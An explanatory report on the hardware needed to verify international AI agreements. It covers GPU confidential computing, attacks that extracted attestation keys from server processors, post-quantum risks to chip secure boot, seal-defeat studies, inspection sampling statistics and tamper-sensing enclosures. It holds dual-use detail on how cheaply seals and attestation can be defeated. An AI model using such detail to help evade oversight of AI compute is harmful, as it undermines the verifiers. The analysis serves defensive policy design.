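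Nvidia introduced confidential computing to its data-centre GPUs with the H100 in 2023, but the GPU depends on the server's main processor. The workload starts on that processor in a protected virtual machine, using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, both of which encrypt the virtual machine's memory. The virtual machine requests an attestation from the GPU and checks it. The two then set up a temporary key and encrypt the data that passes between them. The customer must therefore trust two chips, usually from two companies.

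The same arrangement could produce evidence about AI training. Petrie and Aarne mention two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that are developing signed records for this purpose. Keys in the processor and the GPU sign a list of the software that a machine first loaded, and a temporary key signs the code and data that followed. An auditor with the full logs can check that the developer ran what it claimed to run. Petrie and Aarne expect such records to be fast to deploy and possibly good enough for domestic regulation.

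But the owner can also run different software outside the protected area, and confidential computing does not stop a chip from doing forbidden work. The records are evidence only about the work they cover. A chip could have been doing anything while it produced no records, so a verifier would have to treat unexplained gaps as suspicious.

Confidential computing, like most commercial hardware security, is also not designed to withstand physical attacks. According to Bellemare, current commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs) exclude these attacks from their threat models, along with attacks that exploit information leaked through signals such as power use. Petrie and Aarne found in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its version of confidential computing was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Some blockchain projects work around this by accepting only machines in a cloud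 company's data centre, but that does not help when the verifier suspects the cloud company.

In 2025, academic teams with physical access and cheap equipment defeated attestation on current Intel and AMD server platforms. Two attacks worked only on servers with an older type of memory, but a third, published in October, also worked on the newer type. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. They then used the keys to run AI work outside the protected area while passing the check for Nvidia's confidential computing.

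SecurityWeek reported that the equipment can be built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $1,000. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) says the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system. That control is an obstacle for a thief in somebody else's data centre, but an owner already has it. In the earlier break-even calculation's terms, the researchers had paid most of the development cost, and the cost per machine was low.

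Intel and AMD both published advisories saying that physical attacks of this kind fall outside what their products promise to prevent, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. This is a fair answer to a cloud customer who trusts the provider to guard its servers. For a treaty inspector, it means that the manufacturers do not vouch for an attestation from a server that its owner physically controls.

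The researchers attacked the GPU's confidential computing through the main processor, on which it relies, and did not report extracting a key from the GPU itself. The same attack would not defeat a location check that uses only a key inside the accelerator, although nobody has shown that current GPUs would withstand a similar effort. The result is more damaging to workload records, because they depend on the processor to attest to what it sent to the GPU.

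Confidential computing's support for many GPUs has improved since the first versions. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's implementation as an early-access release limited to a single server with an Intel or AMD processor. It did not yet support Nvidia's own Grace processors. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would extend confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs, including the processors and the connections between them. A training run on 16,000 GPUs would occupy more than 220 such racks, so the verifier would need to combine the records from all of them, and the traffic between racks would need its own encryption.

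### When the cryptography has to change

Sensors and shields do not help against an attacker who can forge signatures mathematically. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each, while testing unreleased AI models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards are meant to withstand quantum computers and rest on different mathematics. Both companies have moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

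Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the affected signature schemes include those used in AI chips. It matters for chips in any case, because their schemes are among the hardest to change. A web server can switch schemes with a software update, but a chip checks signatures with fixed start-up code that no update can change.

If someone breaks the signature scheme that a chip uses at start-up, the maker can write new firmware that uses a sound scheme for everything else. But the chip's fixed start-up code will still check firmware with the broken scheme, so it will also accept forged firmware. The forger does not have to open anything, so an inspector will find no broken seals, and the same forgery works on every chip of that model.

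| Use of cryptography | What a break allows | How the maker can replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections | Reading recorded traffic | Software or firmware update |
| Attestations | Forged statements in the name of registered chips | Firmware update, and a newly registered key for each chip |
| Operating licences | Unlimited forged licences | Firmware update if firmware does the checking, new chips if a fixed circuit does |
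| Secure boot | Any firmware on every chip of that model | New chips, unless the fixed code already includes a second scheme |

A chip can register a new attestation key by generating it and signing it with the old one, as long as the old signature scheme is still secure. Once that scheme is broken, an attacker could forge the signature on a false key, so the maker would have to register each chip again under supervision.

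Chipmakers often leave room in a chip's fuses for several public keys, so that they can retire one if someone steals the matching private key. The spare keys do not help if the signature scheme is broken, because the chip uses the same scheme with every key.

Ansari describes a design by James Petrie that enforces operating licences with thousands of small security blocks spread across an AI chip. Each block checks licences independently and can cut off some essential logic, so an attacker gains little by disabling one. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. But every block has its public keys in mask ROM and a compact circuit for elliptic-curve signatures, which a large enough quantum computer could forge. Post-quantum replacements are much larger. At the security level required for US national security systems, an ML-DSA signature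 takes 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for its elliptic-curve predecessor.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to speed up their transition to quantum-resistant cryptography. It warned that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime, and that buying devices without quantum-resistant protection could lead to costly hardware replacement (gHale, 2026, *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). The NSA also wants new systems to have spare processing power and memory for future algorithms. It stressed that the ability to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

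A chipmaker cannot make everything replaceable. Secure boot is trustworthy because nobody can alter its first step, and if a start-up procedure accepts changes, it needs some other fixed check that they are genuine. The chipmaker still has to choose which scheme to use for that last fixed check.

Choosing a post-quantum scheme does not guarantee lasting security. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers. Otto reports that Anthropic later found a method that weakens the mathematics behind ML-DSA. The method does not break ML-DSA in practice, and Anthropic and OpenAI say it is unrelated to the weaknesses described in their joint statement. However, Anthropic said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

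In a cautious design, the fixed code could require two signatures based on different mathematical ideas, so that a forger would have to break both. One could be a hash-based signature, whose security depends only on the hash function, which secure boot needs anyway. The NSA approves two such schemes for signing firmware. In these schemes, each private key can safely produce only a limited number of signatures, which is acceptable for firmware because a maker signs it rarely.

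Such a change would reach the world's AI chips as slowly as any other new hardware feature. If work began now, the new chips would displace older accelerators in frontier AI development between 2030 and 2034, based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years. The US government's deadline for its own transition is 2030. Companies that started earlier will finish sooner, and zeroRISC has already worked on quantum-secure boot, according to Petrie and Aarne.

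Chips already in service will keep their current start-up code. For systems that operators cannot fix, the NSA advises deciding which matter most and monitoring them closely, according to R Street Institute's summary in *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026). If the owner of such a chip is the suspected attacker, someone else must monitor it, using tools that do not rely on the chip's own signature.

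## Seals, cameras and inspections that reveal tampering

Seals, cameras and inspectors can monitor a chip without relying on its signature. They do little to keep a determined owner out, so their value depends on the trace a break-in leaves.

### What makes a trace useful

The trace left by tampering must be hard to avoid. A sticker across the lid of a server won't reveal tampering if someone can reach the chip by unscrewing the back panel. The trace must also be hard to repair or counterfeit, because an owner with a supply of identical stickers can replace a broken one. Finally, an inspector who does not trust the owner must be able to read the trace. The inspector therefore has to bring the reading equipment and the reference records, since an owner who supplied either could make every seal pass.

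The owner may also distrust the inspectors, since a camera or power meter they install might collect trade secrets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes letting the owner examine a random sample of the devices for functions that nobody agreed to, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspection. The paper would protect the meters with tamper-evident containers, and describes tamper-proof ones as much harder to build.

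An inspector learns less from a seal in a data centre than from one in a nuclear plant. Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and so distinguish reactor fuel from weapons material. As *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out, permitted and prohibited computations leave no physical traces by which an inspector could tell them apart. An intact seal on a server is evidence only that nobody has opened the case. To find out whether the chips inside followed the rules, the inspector has to check the meters and signed records that the seal protects.

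### Seals that an owner cannot copy

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has used the same basic metal seal since the 1960s. Wagman's *Small device, big effect* describes it as a copper and brass capsule that closes over the ends of a wire. An inspector threads the wire around a container or through a hatch, and nobody can open either without cutting the wire or forcing the capsule.

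Each seal has a number, but an owner could stamp the same number on a copy. The IAEA therefore also scratches a random pattern into the inside surfaces and records it before use. A forger would have to reproduce every scratch, including its depth and ragged edges. But the inspector has to cut the seal off and take it to headquarters in Vienna to compare the scratches, so the owner may wait weeks for a verdict.

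A newer version, made of aluminium and polycarbonate, needs no battery and lets the inspector do the comparison on the spot. When attaching the seal, the inspector takes three reference photographs of its surface pattern with a special lens and light. On the next visit, the inspector photographs the seal again and compares the two sets.

Fibre-optic seals replace the wire with a loop of glass fibre. Cutting the loop interrupts the light, and the fibre is difficult to rejoin without changing how light passes through it. An electronic version sends regular pulses around the loop. Unlike a metal seal, it logs the time of any interruption, but it needs power. The IAEA is replacing its older electronic optical seals with a new model, which it had installed at eight facilities in four countries by mid-2025.

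Random patterns can also protect a case directly. An inspector could coat the joint between a server's lid and body with clear resin containing reflective flakes, then photograph it under light from several angles. Opening the lid would break the resin, and nobody, including the resin's manufacturer, could recreate the original positions and angles of thousands of flakes.

*Puck Passive Loop Seal* (White, Parada and colleagues, 2024) describes a seal developed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory. The seal is a transparent disc about three centimetres wide, filled with fragments of coloured beads. The random arrangement of the fragments identifies the disc. If someone drills into the disc or pulls out its wire, air gets in and permanently turns the beads black.

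### Cameras and remote checks

The natural place to seal AI hardware is the server case. One case often holds eight accelerators, so 100,000 accelerators would need about 12,500 sealed cases. Every repair that requires opening a case also breaks its seal, so it is important to know who opened the case and when.

Cameras can supply that information. Petrie and Aarne think that nuclear-style seals and round-the-clock video would be fairly simple to adapt to AI chips, and note that data centres typically have cameras already. Those cameras belong to the owner, so a verifier would need its own, or at least footage signed inside the camera with a key the owner could not obtain. The cameras also need protection, which is why the IAEA puts seals on its own.

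The simplest scheme in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is for inspectors to count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. This requires no changes to the chips and could start immediately. But a camera pointed at a rack cannot show what a technician is doing inside an open case.

Between visits, the verifier can check a system remotely. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes recording a hash of the system's code during an inspection and comparing it with later hashes. A small device attached to the system could calculate and broadcast a new hash at intervals. This device would need its own seal, because a tampered device could keep sending the old hash.

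A remote check can also depend on the physical state of the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure whose walls contain a physically unclonable function, so that the chip derives its signing key from the walls' electrical properties. Opening the enclosure changes those properties, so the chip can no longer derive the correct key. They also suggest having each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal and investigating any that misses one.

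### What happened when a laboratory attacked seals

By 2006, Roger Johnston's Vulnerability Assessment Team had spent 15 years studying seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and it later continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory. The team counted a seal as defeated only if someone could open it and then reseal or replace it without inspectors noticing during a normal inspection, so simply tearing a seal off did not count.

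Johnston and Garcia examined 94 seals in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*. Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) reported 289 attacks on 198 seals in *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*. *New Research on Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006) gives the fullest figures, covering 393 attacks on 244 seals. The team defeated all 244 using tools and supplies that almost anyone could get. The table gives figures for the fastest attack on each seal.

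| Measure | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

Some seals took much longer to defeat. A press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory gives attack times ranging from three seconds to two hours. Price was almost no guide to quality. The most expensive seals cost 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but each extra dollar added an average of only 0.3 seconds to the time an attack took. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Defeating Existing Tamper-Indicating Seals*, more than half of the seals were in use for critical applications, and about 19% played a role in nuclear safeguards.

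These figures correspond to two terms in the earlier break-even calculation, the cost of developing an attack and the cost of repeating it. One practised person, taking 1.4 minutes per seal, could defeat 10,000 average seals in about 233 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. The supplies would cost about $6,200, a tiny fraction of the value of 10,000 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne accept that attackers can apparently break some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to do this unnoticed to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators. If they are right, the difficulty comes from the cameras, the staff who might talk and the risk of a sudden visit, because the seals themselves would add little delay.

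The evidence behind the figures varies in strength. For 7% of the attacks, the team ran blind or double-blind tests with people who used or inspected the seals, and for another 7% it ran less formal tests. For 52%, users or inspectors accepted that the attack would work after a demonstration or briefing. For the remaining 34%, no user was available, so the team relied on its own judgement. The attack times are those of a well-practised person, and becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. Even so, inspectors missed attacks in the blind tests, and ordinary seals would still look weak unless the other results were wrong by a very wide margin.

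Johnston reported that 60% of the attacks had simple and inexpensive countermeasures, mostly changes in how people install and inspect the seals. Another 27% had feasible countermeasures that were more difficult or costly. Above all, he wanted inspectors to know the likely attacks on the particular seal they are checking, to handle examples of attacked seals and to practise. The 2002 study had already found that users almost never made such changes. One reason may be overconfidence. *Some Comments on Choosing Seals & on PSA Label Seals* (Johnston, 2006) warns that makers, vendors and users all tend to overestimate how hard their seals are to defeat.

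He also thought that conventional seals have a basic design flaw. They have to preserve evidence of tampering until an inspector arrives, which gives the intruder time to hide the damage or install a fresh copy. His team built nearly two dozen prototypes of "anti-evidence" seals, which hold a piece of secret information and erase it at the first sign of tampering. The intruder then has no damage to hide, and would have to restore information that no longer exists. An enclosure that loses its key when someone opens it uses the same principle.

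### How nuclear inspectors combine seals with other evidence

The IAEA uses seals together with cameras and inspections. The agency reports that its core group of about 275 inspectors verified around 27,900 seals in 2021. Its figures from around that time also include 1,563 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities and 137 facilities under remote monitoring. Inspectors count and measure the nuclear material and compare the results with the state's accounts. The standard safeguards agreement lets the agency carry out some routine inspections unannounced, on the principle of random sampling.

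Each of these methods covers a weakness in another. A seal can show that a cask was opened but usually not when, whereas a camera records the time but may have a blocked view. A surprise visit leaves a cheater less time to repair a seal, and measuring the material can reveal a loss even if the seal and the camera footage look normal. A cheater must therefore defeat several methods at once and keep their records consistent. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) make the same case for layering imperfect methods in AI, and think inspectors would probably need chips with activity logs to detect a forbidden training run.

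The agency also keeps changing its equipment. White and colleagues recommend replacing individual seals periodically, because the longer a seal stays in place, the longer an attacker has to plan. Attackers also have more time to plan when a design stays in use for long, and the metal capsule has been in service for more than 45 years. In some storage areas the IAEA now uses a laser curtain that detects anyone entering, so inspectors don't have to seal every cask. At seven Canadian facilities, machine-learning software helps inspectors review the camera footage. New inspectors take a six-month introductory course, which provides some of the training that Johnston called for.

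Ansari considers inspection the most straightforward way to verify an AI agreement, but also labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. He also notes that border detectors can find nuclear material because it is radioactive, while a smuggled chip does not emit radiation. Inspectors can visit only if the state lets them in, and no one can learn anything from a passive seal until an inspector returns to read it. The IAEA's director general told its board in June that the agency had stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026).

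### How many chips an inspector must examine

An inspector does not need to examine every chip to find out whether a large number have been altered. Suppose the owner has altered a fraction *f* of its chips, and the inspector notices an altered chip with probability *d*. A randomly chosen chip then exposes the cheating with probability *d*·*f*. If the inspector examines *n* chips, the probability of missing everything is about

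(1 − *d*·*f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 1% of the chips are altered and the inspector notices every altered chip (*d* = 1), each inspection has a 0.99 probability of finding nothing. The probability of finding nothing in 300 inspections is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. If the inspector notices only half of the altered chips, it takes about 600 inspections to reach the same 5%. The size of the fleet barely matters, so 300 inspections are about as informative for a million chips as for 100,000.

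The formula becomes less accurate when inspectors examine a large part of the fleet, because they do not pick the same chip twice. It is then easier to start from the number of altered chips, *k*, in a fleet of *N*. Each altered chip goes undetected with probability 1 − *d*·*n*/*N*, so the chance that they all go undetected is about (1 − *d*·*n*/*N*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The table applies this to a fleet of 100,000 chips.

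| Altered chips | Inspections for a 95% chance of detection, *d* = 1 | The same, *d* = 0.5 | Inspections for a 10% chance, *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 11 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 5,900 | 105 |
| 10 | 26,000 | 52,000 | 1,050 |
| 1 | 95,000 | Impossible | 10,000 |

Large-scale cheating can be detected with relatively few inspections. If the state in the earlier example had to alter all 2,000 of the chips it diverted, a perfect inspector would need about 150 random inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A 10% chance of detection can deter a covert adversary if the penalty is heavy enough, and the last column shows that this takes 11 inspections when 1% of the chips are altered.

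The owner could alter fewer chips, but then it might not recover the cost of developing the attack. In the earlier hypothetical example, the owner had to alter about 1,100 chips to break even. With that many altered, 300 inspections would have a better than 95% chance of exposing the scheme.

By the same arithmetic, inspection is a poor defence against the theft of a single key. To have a 95% chance of finding one altered chip among 100,000, a perfect inspector would have to examine 95,000. An inspector with *d* = 0.5 who examined all 100,000 would have only a 50% chance. The thief might also finish long before anyone arrives, and revoking the key would not recover any model weights already unlocked with it. An owner could report the damaged chip as broken and throw it away, so inspectors need to examine discarded chips as well as those in service.

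The calculation holds only if the inspector chooses the chips at random from a complete list and the owner doesn't learn the choice in time to swap or repair them. Inspectors who sample sealed cases should count cases instead of chips. If each server holds eight chips, a thousand altered chips could be spread across a thousand servers or fill 125, which would leave far fewer bad cases for the inspector to find.

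The formula also assumes that the inspector's mistakes are independent, which Johnston's results give good reason to doubt. If an owner has found a way to reseal cases that fools the standard inspection, that method will probably work every time. If there is a 50% chance that the owner has such a method, the probability of detection cannot rise above 50%, however many seals the inspector checks. Extra inspections of the same kind can catch tampering that the inspector missed through carelessness, but they do not help when the resealing method fools the inspection itself.

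Combining checks helps if they fail for different reasons. Two independent checks that each detect half of the altered chips will together detect 75%, which reduces the inspections needed in the 1% case from 600 to about 400. More importantly, forging a seal does not hide changes inside the server from an X-ray. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for inspecting critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using techniques such as radiography, material analysis and electrical testing.

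Ansari also mentions destructive testing, which is part of the highest level of an AI auditing framework proposed by Miles Brundage and colleagues. They consider that level not yet technically and organisationally feasible. Cutting open a chip might bring *d* close to 1. But at an assumed $30,000 per accelerator, cutting open 300 would cost $9 million, so inspectors would probably save this for chips they already suspected.

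The inspector also needs to find the evidence soon enough. Mittelsteadt cites the standard of Paul Nitze, a former US deputy defence secretary, that verifiers should be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". Quarterly inspections would not meet this standard if the owner could finish a forbidden training run between visits.

### When a broken seal is an accident

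Accidents and ageing can make a seal look as if someone has tampered with it. A technician can snag a wire with a trolley, and adhesive can fail in warm air. Of 83 Sandia seal discs assembled for testing, one changed colour without any tampering, and four more did so when the researchers inserted the wires. Others darkened noticeably within four days at 55 °C, a temperature that equipment inside a server can reach. Even at room temperature, every disc with the rubbery plugs needed for the wires aged, and after three or four months some were dark enough for an inspector to suspect tampering.

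Mature equipment is more reliable. The IAEA says its electronic seals, cameras and other monitoring systems achieved more than 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025. But if 0.1% of seals failed in a fleet of 12,500 sealed servers, honest owners would still have to explain about a dozen failures.

A higher accident rate could hide real cheating. Suppose accidents damage 1% of seals and an inspector checks 300. An honest owner will have three broken seals on average. An owner that has opened another 1% of its cases, without repairing the seals, will have about six. But an honest owner will also have six or more in roughly one inspection out of twelve by chance. If the agreement treats six broken seals as proof of cheating, it will regularly lead to false accusations. If it excuses anything under ten, an owner can open some cases and blame accidents for the broken seals.

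The number of broken seals is a reason to investigate, and the parties need to agree in advance how to do so. An agreement could require the owner to report damage within a day, before it knows which cases the inspector will choose. Staff would leave the server closed and in view of a camera until the inspector had seen it. The inspector could then compare the damage with the footage and the repair log, and test the hardware inside. If the footage showed a wire being snagged and the chip was unaltered, the inspector would close the case. The owner would find it much harder to explain several broken seals in a corner where the camera had also failed.

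The parties also have to decide what happens to the chip in the meantime. Petrie and Aarne want no one to rely on an accelerator again after a possible compromise. The verifier could revoke the chip's key and disregard its reports since the last successful inspection, even if nobody can establish who broke the seal. This does little harm to an honest owner if it happens rarely, and it avoids an accusation that the evidence cannot support. It also works if a disloyal employee or a rival state broke the seal to make the owner look guilty.

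If the doubts extend to a whole data centre, setting aside individual chips is not enough. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), verification would combine cameras, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors. If the treaty's technical body decided that these could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the hardware off, and inspectors or another approved method would confirm that it stayed off. Owners would have a reason to keep good records and look after their seals, because they would lose computing time whenever they could not explain damage to a seal. They would also want a say in who sits on the technical body, since a hostile majority could use a few broken seals as a pretext for shutting down a rival's data centre.

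## Enclosures that sense intrusion

An enclosure with sensors can react to an intrusion within a second, long before an inspector would find a broken seal. Banks have used such enclosures for decades to protect cryptographic coprocessors, small computers that hold secret keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. When the sensors detect an intrusion, the coprocessor erases its keys. A flexHEG would need a similar enclosure around an AI chip.

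### The battery-backed mesh

The best-documented design wraps the whole circuit board in a mesh of fine conducting tracks. *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier et al., 2019) describes the version in IBM's 4765 coprocessor. A flexible plastic sheet made by Gore encloses the board on all sides. It carries four layers of tracks that zigzag across each other without visible gaps, and neighbouring tracks on the most sensitive layer are at most 0.3 mm apart. The sheet is covered in opaque resin that is hard to remove with tools or solvents. The track layout varies between devices, so an intruder who has mapped one device cannot use that map to decide where to drill into another.

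A circuit inside the enclosure continuously measures the electrical resistance of the tracks. If someone cuts a track or connects two of them, the resistance leaves its normal range and the circuit erases the keys. Other enclosures measure capacitance, the ability of neighbouring conductors to store electric charge. Capacitance also changes when an object comes close to the tracks, so these sensors can react to a tool before it breaks anything.

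Some attacks leave the mesh intact, so designers add other sensors. Petrie and Aarne list sensors for radiation, lasers, voltage disturbances, temperature and the rate of temperature change. Temperature matters partly because very cold memory keeps its contents longer after losing power, which could give an intruder time to read a key. Petrie and Aarne suggest spreading the sensors around the enclosure and having each trigger the response independently, so an attacker cannot defeat them all by disabling one component.

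The enclosure also has to work when the device is unplugged, so a battery powers the monitoring circuit and the memory that holds the keys. This memory is volatile (it loses its contents without power), so an intruder who disconnects the battery also destroys the keys.

But the battery makes the device inconvenient to ship and own. The maker has to switch on the monitoring at the factory, so heat, cold or vibration during shipping can cause a false alarm. According to Immler and colleagues, makers typically use priority shipping and insulated boxes with gel packs. IBM specifies an operating range of only 10 to 35 °C for the 4765. A rival module from HP used ten batteries, two on its carrier board and eight on an expansion card. If the batteries run down, the owner loses the keys even if nobody has tampered with the device.

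Obermaier and Immler (2018) argue in *The Past, Present, and Future of Physical Security Enclosures* that low-power monitoring conflicts with sensitive measurement. A circuit that has to run for years on a battery cannot take the frequent, precise readings needed to detect the smallest disturbances. An AI server has plenty of power while it is running, so the conflict matters mainly during shipping, storage and repairs.

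### What a Level 4 certificate covers

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for devices that protect cryptographic keys. The current version, FIPS 140-3, has four levels. The table gives the main physical requirements in simplified form.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering, or locks that are hard to pick |
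| 3 | A strong case, and erasure of the keys when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys, with protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

Staat, Tobisch and colleagues describe certified devices at the top two levels in *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021). Amazon's key-management module, at Level 3, had a hard metal case and a switch that triggered erasure if someone lifted the removable cover. The IBM 4767, at Level 4, had a mesh around the whole module and sensors for voltage and temperature. A mesh is likely to detect a small hole drilled through the enclosure, which a cover switch would probably miss.

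Devices at the same certification level can differ greatly. HP sold its module in Level 3 and Level 4 versions. The only apparent difference Immler and colleagues found was that the Level 4 version also erased its keys outside a certain temperature range. Both versions used a mesh with tracks and gaps 1 mm wide, more than three times the spacing in IBM's envelope. The mesh formed a single loop, with the same layout in every device. A buyer therefore cannot judge from the certification level alone how small a hole an enclosure can detect.

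In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with Level 4 certification, from IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. The list changes as products age. Immler and colleagues had earlier named HP, IBM and Ultra Electronics AEP as the makers of the most strongly protected modules. NIST also planned to move the remaining certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, to a historical list in September 2026, so there may no longer be four current Level 4 devices.

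None of the four is an AI accelerator, and certification is weak evidence that any of them would stop a state. Evaluators have limited time and money. Under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, they score each attack by the effort it takes, and a device passes if the easiest attack they find scores high enough. Immler and colleagues point out that some attack will always be possible and that the only question is how much effort it takes. A certificate also does not separate the effort of developing an attack from the effort of repeating it, which matters more to an owner with thousands of chips.

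Makers keep the details of their enclosures secret, so outsiders can add little to the evaluators' findings. Petrie and Aarne found no public report of anyone breaking the IBM or Private Machines devices, though a state that had done so would have good reason to keep it secret. They were unsure how well the devices would resist state-backed attackers.

An owner might also look for a weakness in the software, as one publicly known failure shows. The IBM 4758, an older coprocessor, had good protection against physical attack, according to an analysis by the security engineer Ross Anderson that Staat and colleagues cite. But in 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted a secret key from it through its software interface. They did not touch the casing, so the mesh and sensors could not have helped. The software accepted each of their commands as legitimate, but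 its designers had not foreseen what a dishonest insider could learn by combining them. IBM later corrected the software.

A flexHEG would also have this kind of interface, since its guarantee processor must accept updates and rules from outside. Its designers would need to check combinations of permitted commands as carefully as they check the enclosure.

Enclosures can also fail because their sensors do not cover every way in. Staat and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Saar Drimer, Steven Murdoch and Anderson, who got past the tamper protection of two payment terminals and recovered card details and PINs. The terminals' tamper sensors did not protect every route to the sensitive wiring. Complete coverage will be harder to achieve for an AI server than for a payment terminal because the server has many cables and openings.

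### Radio sensing

A mesh large enough to surround a server is expensive and fragile. A few antennas can cover the same space with radio waves. Inside a metal case, a signal travels from one antenna to another by many paths, bouncing off walls, boards and cables. The combined paths strengthen the signal at some frequencies and weaken it at others. An object that enters the case alters some of the paths, which changes this pattern of strong and weak frequencies.

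Staat and colleagues call their design an anti-tamper radio. Someone trustworthy first records a reference pattern when the device is known to be intact. From then on, the radio keeps measuring the pattern and comparing it with the reference. If the signal at one frequency had strength *a* in the reference and has strength *b* now, the difference is

*d* = (*a* − *b*)<sup>2</sup> / (*a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup>).

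A fall from 10 to 9 gives a *d* of about 0.006, and a fall from 10 to 5 gives 0.2. Dividing by *a*<sup>2</sup> + *b*<sup>2</sup> gives weak frequencies as much influence as strong ones. The system averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold.

To test the idea, the researchers had a robot lower metal needles of different thicknesses to chosen depths through holes in the lid of a case. In an empty aluminium box, the radio could detect a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. Detection was harder in a working server, because its fans moved and its processors heated and cooled. The team ran the server for ten days, switching the processors between idle and full load, and used a needle 1 mm thick inserted 40 mm deep.

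At first, normal changes in the server hid some of the needles, so the researchers collected 300 measurements of the untouched server and discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most. This step requires no examples of tampering, so a manufacturer could repeat it for every device. The radio then detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions with a laboratory instrument, and at 90 to 108 with commercial radio chips costing less than $5 each.

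The 117 positions leave out much of the server. The needle could reach 170 positions, but most of the other 53 were in a region the antennas barely covered. The researchers say this region would need more antennas. The radio is also insensitive close to the walls, so the underside of a circuit board mounted near the bottom of the case could be exposed. A manufacturer would have to map these blind spots for each server model and either cover them or keep sensitive parts out of them.

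The researchers tested only metal needles and note that materials which disturb radio waves less need careful study. Each measurement took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory instrument and 700 with the cheap chips, though neither setup was optimised for speed.

The figures are also weak evidence about false alarms, because the researchers set the threshold so that none of their measurements of the untouched server would raise one. Even with a threshold set in advance, ten days without a false alarm on one server would reveal little about a large fleet. A server with a 25% chance of a false alarm each day would still get through ten days without one about 6% of the time, and at that rate the earlier fleet of 12,500 servers would produce more than 3,000 false alarms a day. The true rate may be far lower, but establishing this would require a much longer test on many servers.

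Another practical problem is that the original system measured signals across 7 GHz of the radio spectrum, which could interfere with other services and break radio regulations. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, tried using only 20 MHz. They tested this on a desktop computer with a thinner needle, 0.3 mm thick and inserted 20 mm deep.

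They also installed a programmable reflecting surface, a panel with 64 elements that can each change how they reflect radio waves. They chose its settings while the fan was running and found a pattern that the fan hardly disturbed. The table compares these results with those of Staat and colleagues. In every row, the researchers set the threshold so that it produced no false alarms on their own data.

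| Test | Intrusions missed |
|---|---|
| Server, laboratory instrument | 1–3% |
| Server, cheap radio chips | 8–23% |
| Desktop, 7 GHz | 0% |
| Desktop, 20 MHz, fan off, random surface settings | 24% |
| Desktop, 20 MHz, fan on, random surface settings | 77% |
| Desktop, 20 MHz, fan on, optimised surface settings | 23% |

The result with the fan off depends on the frequency. At another frequency with the same bandwidth, the radio missed 77% of needles. When the researchers turned the fan on without changing the threshold, the radio caught more needles but also raised an alarm for 83% of its measurements of the untouched computer.

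Shaygan Tabar and colleagues also considered an attacker who transmits a signal into the case to disguise an intrusion. An owner with an identical server to practise on might be able to predict the necessary signal, which Staat and colleagues had assumed nobody could do. If the reflecting surface has secret, changing settings, the attacker no longer knows what to imitate. In the most favourable frequency ranges, fewer than 10% of the disguised intrusions escaped detection. The researchers simulated the disguise using recorded measurements and made it easier for the attacker than it would be in practice.

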